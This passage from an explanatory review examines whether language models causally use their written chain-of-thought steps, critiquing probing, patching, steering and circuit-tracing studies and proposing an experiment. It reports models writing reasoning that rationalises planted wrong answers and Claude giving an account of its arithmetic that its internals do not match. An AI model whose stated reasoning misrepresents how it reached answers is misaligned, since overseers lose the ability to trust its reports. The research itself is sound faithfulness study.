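Steering changed many answers too, and worked better than equally large changes in random directions. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, it stated correct premises and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so the written argument can't have determined the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer and may have pushed the model directly towards "yes"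 or "no". Steering had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason.

### Three explanations for an early answer

Suppose a probe could read "negative" from GPT-5.4 before it wrote anything about the very slow film. The cue-matching account would easily explain this, because the review contains the word "slow", but the model might also have weighed the whole review in one pass. Similarly, in the duck-egg problem, a capable model can subtract seven from sixteen and double the result without writing anything, so an early 18 could come from a real calculation.

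Recomputation leads to the same observation in the step tests, because a model can work out the answer from the question before it reaches the steps. A decoder would then find the answer early whether the original chain had been essential or useless, so how early the answer can be decoded is poor evidence of how the model produced it.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that a probe applied during the chain may detect the word a model is about to write instead of a decision it has made. In one test, the probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, but its score reached 0.857 one token before. When a chain mentioned other candidates first, probes recovered the candidate about to appear far more accurately than the final answer. The study also found the opposite with a different model and task, where the final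 answer was easier to recover. A sudden rise in a probe's score can therefore reflect either a decision or an upcoming word.

Activation patching can test whether hidden states from a chain of thought are enough to produce an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying these states into a run where the same model answered directly. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B recovered the answer. This is causal evidence that some of the states are useful, but it doesn't show whether they reflect calculation or copying, because a state from a token after "= 18" could just carry the number 18.

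### Corrupting steps along the chain

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a chain that matters most. They put an error into one step, deleted all the later steps, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. This provides causal evidence about the chain because it intervenes on the text, but it doesn't directly change anything inside the model.

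The measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let $M$ be the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, divided by the typical spread of the model's logits. The effect of a corruption is

$$\text{NLDD} = 100\times\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|}$$

A value of 50 means the corruption removed half of the preference. Zero means it left the preference unchanged, and a negative value means it strengthened the preference.

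On GSM8K, the average was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented creatures, Llama scored 20.6 and DeepSeek 84.3 in both results tables, though the text swaps the two figures. Gemma scored −52.5 there and answered 99% of the problems correctly.

Gemma's preference for the right answer grew by about half when its reasoning chain was corrupted and cut short, so the chain was affecting that preference, apparently for the worse. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that its reasoning is a rationalization with no causal role, but a chain with no causal role would give a score near zero.

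Their main claim is that the effect peaks at a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps contribute little. Their table of peaks gives the following positions:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

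Only three of the nine peaks fall within the stated range. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the peak is at the last step.

The deletion makes even an accurate peak hard to interpret. Write $M_{\text{cut}}$ for the preference after a chain that stops at the same step without an error. Then

$$M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupt}} = \big(M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{cut}}\big)+\big(M_{\text{cut}}-M_{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

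The first difference is the effect of losing the later steps, and the second is the effect of the error. In the shorter duck-egg chain, changing the first line to $16-3-4=8$ and deleting the second removes the only line that states 18. A model that simply copied 18 from that line would lose its preference for 18, and the loss would be attributed to the first step. Ye and colleagues admit that a low score in their design could mean either that the model barely relies on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the rest of the chain.

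They also report a "mapping gap" on the bracket task. A probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma got 0% of the answers right. They conclude that the model had the information but failed to use it. In their example, however, each step ends by stating the number of open brackets. The probe read the hidden state at that point, so it could have been picking up the number written in the text.

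Gemma's 0% accuracy is suspicious for the same reason as some of Basu and Chakraborty's scores, because guessing among a few types of bracket should sometimes succeed. Ye and colleagues also say they kept only examples that the model answered correctly. At 0% accuracy there would be no such examples, yet they report an NLDD of about 12 for Gemma on this task.

### Steps that a model represents as important

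Nikankin and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used probes to predict which steps matter rather than the final answer. They took the labels from their earlier procedure for reducing a chain to a small core. They labeled a step important if it survived to the end, and removable if they dropped it in the first round because it had so little measured influence on the other steps. They excluded steps removed in later rounds, which were probably the hardest to classify.

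Half of the steps in the test were important, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored at least 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, scored 60% or less, even when that text included the problem and the preceding steps. A step's hidden states depend only on that step and the text before it, so the probes could predict its importance before the model had written anything that used the step.

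The comparison with Gemini favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and Gemini was given none. ModernBERT, a text model that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison. It also did worse than the probes, although it improved when it was also given the preceding text. When the reasoning model processed each step without its context, probe accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. Simple features such as a step's length or position explained little of the result.

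Some of the accuracy may come from how the data was split. Individual steps appear to have been assigned at random, in which case steps from one chain could be in both the training and test sets. The patching study kept each chain's states together because they are strongly correlated, and doing the same would be useful here.

Nikankin and colleagues passed one model's reasoning chains through a second model and trained probes on the second model's hidden states. These probes predicted the first model's important steps about as well as the original probes did. The probes therefore seem to detect what a step contributes to a solution, which any capable model can represent when it processes the chain, and not necessarily whether the first model used that step.

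The probe results are correlational, so they can't show that either model uses this signal. A removable step may still have been used, since the reduction can discard one of two solutions that the model drew on. Still, the result makes one version of the cue-matching account, in which the model treats its steps as separate triggers, less likely, at least for hard maths problems. Such a model would have little need to represent how much each step contributes given the steps before it.

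### Making a model take up or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues tried to control whether a model used a particular step. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of steps with high and low True Thinking Scores, their measure of a step's causal effect. They then added or subtracted this difference at one layer, for every token in a chosen step.

They ran two tests on three small reasoning models. In the first, the model kept its right answer after they put an error into the next step. They then steered the model towards using that step and counted how often its answer became wrong. In the second, the error had made the answer wrong, and they steered the model away from the step to see whether the right answer returned.

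| Answers changed, lowest to highest across models and test sets | Random direction | Zhao and colleagues' direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to take up a step | 1.5–21.5% | 14.0–59.5% |
| Steered to ignore a step | 20.6–76.5% | 35.3–91.2% |

Their direction beat the random one in every combination, by 9 to 54 points in the first test and 6 to 39 in the second. Zhao and colleagues call the second effect far stronger than that of random vectors, which is true for the Qwen-2.5 model but not for Llama on MATH, where the rates were 54.2% for their direction and 47.9% for the random one. It makes sense that random changes work well in this test, because any disturbance that makes a wrong step harder to read lets the model fall back on the correct text before it. All the figures come from the best layer for each method, so they are higher than a layer chosen in advance would give.

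In the first test, the model might have answered wrongly because steering damaged its calculation, rather than because it followed the error. Random changes of the same size rarely produced wrong answers, which makes general damage less likely. Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong answer, but it would be more convincing to check whether the new answer was the one that follows from the error.

A third experiment avoids this problem by testing whether steering could correct wrong answers. In these cases, the earlier steps contained errors, and the model's final answer did not follow a later self-check that was correct. Steering the model towards the check recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, and damage alone is unlikely to do that so often.

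Steering towards a step raised attention to it by 193% on average, and steering away lowered it by 32.3%. But directly increasing the attention weights changed only 5 to 25% of answers in the first test, usually far fewer than steering did. Greater attention accompanies the use of a step but doesn't seem to be enough to cause it. This is another reason to doubt Basu and Chakraborty's attention measurements.

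### From used steps to separate pathways

The steering results are the most direct internal evidence that a model may or may not use a step in its prompt. Written steps can therefore matter, but even a fluent, correct step may have no influence. How often each happens in a large commercial model is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues selected their cases and steered small models.

It is harder to determine whether the steps a model uses form separate pathways. When steering makes a model ignore a wrong step and the right answer returns, the model must have had another way to reach it. It could have used a second line of reasoning, worked directly from the question, or taken the result from an earlier line that states it. In the duck-egg chain with both solutions, steering a model away from any single step might leave the answer at 18 for any of these reasons.

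Steering could help separate the two accounts if researchers applied it to groups of steps, with the question withheld and the stated totals hidden. They could suppress the solution that counts the eggs sold, then the one that subtracts the value of the eggs kept, and then both. If the pathways are redundant, the model should still answer 18 when either solution is suppressed, but not when both are. Researchers could then use patching to check that each solution works independently. Changing the 9 in the model's internal state should alter only the first solution's result, and changing the 32 should alter the second's.

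## Internal evidence of parallel pathways and pattern detectors

Researchers have traced separate pathways inside models, though mostly on tasks much smaller than a word problem. The simplest case is a single calculation that could be one line of a chain of thought. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing anything first.

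They relied on activation patching. The model first processes an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and the researchers save its internal states. They then run "226 − 68 =" and replace the state of one component with the saved one. If that component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. With $P$ for a probability before the patch and $P^*$ for the probability after it, the effect is

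$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, brought the numbers and the operator to the last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then produced the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only the parts they had identified and set everything else to its average value, the model retained 96% of its performance by their measure.

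### Many narrow detectors

About 200 neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for this performance. Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within certain limits. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. For 226 − 68, the answer 158 fits many of the patterns at once, so it gets the highest score even though no single neuron computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

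Disabling all the neurons for one type of pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, so most answers were still correct. But in Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, disabling 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero when they were chosen from all the types that fit a particular sum.

This differs from the redundancy in the duck-egg chain, where either solution is enough. Suppose five detectors each add one point to the score for the answer 158, and the best wrong answer has 3.5 points. If the model loses any one detector, 158 still wins with four points, but if it loses any two, 158 falls behind with three. No single detector is necessary or sufficient, but the model needs at least four of the five.

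Nikankin and colleagues defined the pattern types by looking at the neurons, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. Their results also may not apply to every model. The models they studied treat a number such as 226 as one token, and models that split it into digits, as Qwen's do, might calculate differently.

### Rough size and last digit

In March 2025, two companion papers from Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a wider range of tasks.

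The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features active on a single prompt raise or lower each other and the final answer. To build it, the researchers train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of up to 30 million features. Only a few hundred are active on a given token, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". Extra nodes in the graph stand for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers also suppress or swap features in Claude itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

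For 36 + 59, the graph contains one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The size path combines "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they give 95. For example, if the size path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 would end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

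Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made Claude answer 98. The size path was mostly intact, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should produce 92, but Claude answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

The two paths run in parallel, but each supplies information that the other lacks, so the model needs both to reach the answer. Finding two paths inside a model is therefore not enough to show redundancy. Researchers also have to block one path and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

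When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features behind the answer were the same as for the bare sum, including the rough-size path, which is not part of that method.

Another of their examples is closer to a word problem. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude answers 27 without writing down the 9. The features for 4 + 5 would normally push it to output "9", but here other features detect the form of the expression and direct that result into the multiplication. A model that can do this could also supply a missing step in the duck-egg chain.

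### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains a two-step route that looks like reasoning, in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". It also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like cue matching and may exist because the two names often appear together in text.

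To test the longer route, researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California. Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate fact affects the answer, and the direct link was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin". But the swap also added evidence for Sacramento, so it doesn't show whether the direct link could produce "Austin" without competing evidence. Suppressing Texas without activating another state would better test that.

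Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" in the prompts they studied. They got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples because the method worked on them. The examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common each one is.

### Redundant and cue-driven at once

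Each of the two main accounts explains only part of the arithmetic results. Consistent with the cue-matching account, each detector reacts to a narrow pattern, and the model has no single procedure resembling written subtraction. But the model also combines many detectors, which contradicts that account. Consistent with the redundant-pathways account, the answer will often stay the same when one contribution is lost. But a detector for "between 150 and 180" is not a complete line of reasoning, and it can't produce 158 without the others.

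A model can be both redundant and cue-driven. When it classifies a film review, one detector might respond to "slow", another to the absence of praise and a third to a reasoning step that mentions a critical tone. If their combined score is well above the threshold for "negative", removing that step will not change the answer. Whether this counts as weighing the evidence depends on how the model combines the detectors, particularly whether one cue can change the effect of another, as "never" should when it comes before "slow".

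A narrow detector doesn't have to be superficial either. Claude reused its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which looked nothing like a sum. The journal's volumes count from about 1960, so the calculation was again close to 36 + 59. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

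All these examples concern a single token, and none tests a step in a chain of reasoning. The same mixture of cues and combination may or may not occur when a model reads its own written reasoning.

### Several sources for each written step

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied written reasoning in Llama-2 7B, an early open model. They used PrOntoQA problems about invented creatures, so the model couldn't have learned the facts in training. In one problem, lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are rompuses, rompuses are blue and Max is a lempus. The question is whether Max is blue. The written reasoning repeats that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, then continues with "Max is", and the next word should be "tumpus".

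Several attention heads, all in the second half of the network, wrote the word the model needed into its output in parallel. Dutta and colleagues traced the information back to three sources: the question, the steps already written, and the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The balance among these sources changed during the chain of reasoning. In the early steps, the needed word had not yet appeared in the chain, so it had to come from the question or the worked examples. The steps that made an inference also drew on earlier written steps.

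The worked examples are the clearest case of a cue. They contained some of the same invented names in different roles, so an attention head that copied "tumpus" from them would supply the right word for a bad reason. A sound route and an unsound one thus supported the same word, though heads that copied from the examples became less common as the chain of reasoning went on.

Dutta and colleagues' evidence shows that several sources contribute to one word, but not that any of them would have been enough alone. They traced the routes without blocking them because they expected other parts of the network to compensate. Two later summaries make a stronger claim. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) both describe the model as solving the problem through shortcuts while also following the written procedure. But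 using information from the question isn't necessarily a shortcut, since a valid deduction requires copying "tumpus" from the premise "lempuses are tumpuses."

### Written reasoning against memory

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models take their answers from their written reasoning or from memory. They used 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including distillations of DeepSeek-R1 and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 families. Each model saw only multiple-choice questions it had originally answered correctly.

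Wang and colleagues interfered with the model's reasoning chain by adding a misleading remark, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'". They interfered with its memory by training it further until it associated the question with a particular wrong answer. When they did both at once, with the remark and the planted memory favoring the same wrong answer, the model gave that answer more often than with either alone. When the two favored different answers, some replies followed the remark and others followed the memory.

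The clearest figures for this conflict come from testing an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on maths and logic questions. Wang and colleagues repeated the test after three kinds of further training: training on correct answers without reasoning, reinforcement learning (which rewards successful replies), and reinforcement learning alternated with training to forget memorised answers.

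| Further training | Followed the remark | Followed the planted memory | Followed neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% | 72.5% |
| Correct answers only | 39.2% | 31.1% | 29.7% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 47.9% | 86.9% |
| Reinforcement learning and forgetting | 19.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 89.1% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the influence of the remark and the memory by almost the same proportion, about 31%, so the balance between them hardly changed, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it makes reasoning more dominant. Larger models were also harder to mislead in both ways, and models were harder to mislead on maths and logic questions than on other subjects.

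The expert's remark is also an odd test of reasoning. Wang and colleagues first treat answers that follow it as evidence that the chain influences the model. Later they treat fewer such answers as evidence of stronger reasoning, because the model is keeping to its original argument. Both readings are defensible, but a model that reacts to single cues would also follow the remark. Changing a calculation in the chain would have better tested whether the model combines its steps.

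The distilled models were more easily misled than those that Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning, and more often wrote a chain that justified the planted answer. Basu and Chakraborty cite this finding, yet they list two distillations of DeepSeek-R1 as trained by reinforcement learning and present those models' very high necessity scores in arithmetic as genuine reasoning. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but Wang and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt those scores.

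Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that resolve the conflict. They ranked the attention heads of the R1 distillation by how well their activity predicted which answer the model would give, and selected the top 5%. Most of the best predictors were in layers 12 to 16. Patching these heads with states from the original model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Patching in the opposite direction produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

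This is strong causal evidence about where the planted memory acts, but weaker evidence about ordinary memories, because further training on the test questions created the difference between the two models. The heads also seem to control which answer the model gives, so they aren't evidence of two separate pathways that researchers could block one at a time.

Wang and colleagues stopped the reasoning chain after each step and measured the scores of the possible answers. In some examples, the planted answer scored highest at first, but its lead shrank with each step until the correct answer scored higher. In others, the planted answer scored highest throughout. So a model may start with a remembered answer and still depend on its chain for the final one.

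### Networks that compensate for damage

Disabling part of a network can make that part seem less important than it is, because other parts may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this the Hydra effect, a name that Dutta and colleagues credit to McGrath and colleagues (2023). Dutta and colleagues could disable about 600 of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because they seemed least important, and keep more than 90% of the model's accuracy.

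Ablating a single component therefore has the same weakness as removing a single step when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Mueller recommends disabling a component already found and then searching again, since a backup may become visible only after the main route is gone. Researchers should insert activity as well as remove it. In the duck-egg case, one could start with both solutions missing and restore one. If the model answers 18 again, that solution is enough to produce the answer.

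Barez and colleagues use the Hydra effect to explain why removing a written step often leaves the answer unchanged, and conclude that such a step fails their test of causal relevance. That conclusion doesn't hold in cases of preemption, such as Suzy's and Billy's rocks, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise.

### More than one map of the same network

Even a successful trace may be only one of several possible descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues used two kinds of replacement model to trace how the same network processed an analogy about capital cities. The average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 links in one graph and 3.7 in the other. One graph showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features activating each other, while the other merged them into features in the first layer. The number of pathways a researcher counts can therefore depend on the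 replacement model.

Researchers also describe addition in several ways. Nikankin and colleagues describe overlapping detectors, and the attribution graph shows paths for size and last digit. Ameisen and colleagues also discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who describe numbers in terms of repeating cycles, like positions on a clock. These descriptions partly overlap, and Ameisen and colleagues say their features are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

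The graphs can be wrong as well as incomplete. For each prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's, but it may still compute that output differently. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. The method also holds attention fixed, so a graph can show that information came from a particular step but not why the model took it from there. This is a serious gap for studying how a model uses its reasoning chain.

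Time is another limit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes circuit tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, it usually takes one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph. At that rate, tracing only the final answers for 500 chains would take 500 to 1,000 hours, not counting any checks. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, like those from the small open models in most other internal studies, also can't show how often the newest commercial models use their written steps.

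### A study that could decide

Barez and colleagues propose finding the internal states that correspond to each written step, disabling them and measuring the effect on the answer. Testing single steps would not be enough if the chain contains backups, but researchers could also disable the states for whole solutions. The test problems should have new numbers and be too hard for the model to solve without a chain.

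For example, a farm collects 4,816 eggs, keeps 2,031 and sells the rest for 37 cents each. The chain would contain two solutions, each stopping just before the total:

1. 4,816 − 2,031 = 2,785, then 2,785 × 30 = 83,550 and 2,785 × 7 = 19,495. Adding the two products gives the total.
2. 4,816 × 37 = 178,192 and 2,031 × 37 = 75,147. Subtracting gives the total.

Both lead to 103,045 cents, but that number never appears, and the model must answer immediately. The researchers would keep only problems that the model nearly always gets right with the chain and wrong without it, and would use larger numbers if too few remain. These conditions rule out recomputing the answer from the question or copying a stated total as the main explanations.

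They would then trace the solutions with a second chain, in which the farm keeps 2,030 eggs and the total is 103,082. Patching states from that chain into one solution, while leaving the other intact, would show whether the model is using the patched solution. They would then patch both. Finally, they would block each solution separately and then both together, so that later tokens can't take information from them. The patches and blocks must include punctuation and line breaks, because Lindsey and colleagues found that models sometimes store important information there. As a control, they would block an irrelevant passage of the same length.

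| How the model answers | Chain intact | One solution patched | Both patched | One blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both solutions at once | 103,045 | Confidence split between the totals | 103,082 | 103,045 | Wrong |
| Uses one, with the other as a backup | 103,045 | 103,082 if that one is in use, otherwise 103,045 | 103,082 | 103,045 | Wrong |
| Reacts to a single cue | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
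| Copies a stated total | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Solves the problem again | 103,045 | 103,045 | 103,045 | 103,045 | 103,045 |

Redundant pathways would explain the first two rows, and patching one solution would distinguish them. If the model instead matches single cues, it should fail even with the chain intact, because no single feature of a new problem points to 103,045. Defenders of the cue-matching account might reply that one of the written numbers is a sufficient cue. To test this, researchers could block every step except one. A model that needs a complete solution should then fail, while one that reacts to that number should still succeed.

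The study can't show what happens with a review like "very, very slow", because a model can judge it without a chain. Success in the first two rows wouldn't rule out pattern detectors either, since the model could use them for the final addition or subtraction. Its mistakes would give some indication of whether it did. If it answered 103,048 after the researchers suppressed only the features for the last digits, it would probably be combining a rough size with a separate last digit, as Claude seemed to do when it answered 98 for 36 + 59.
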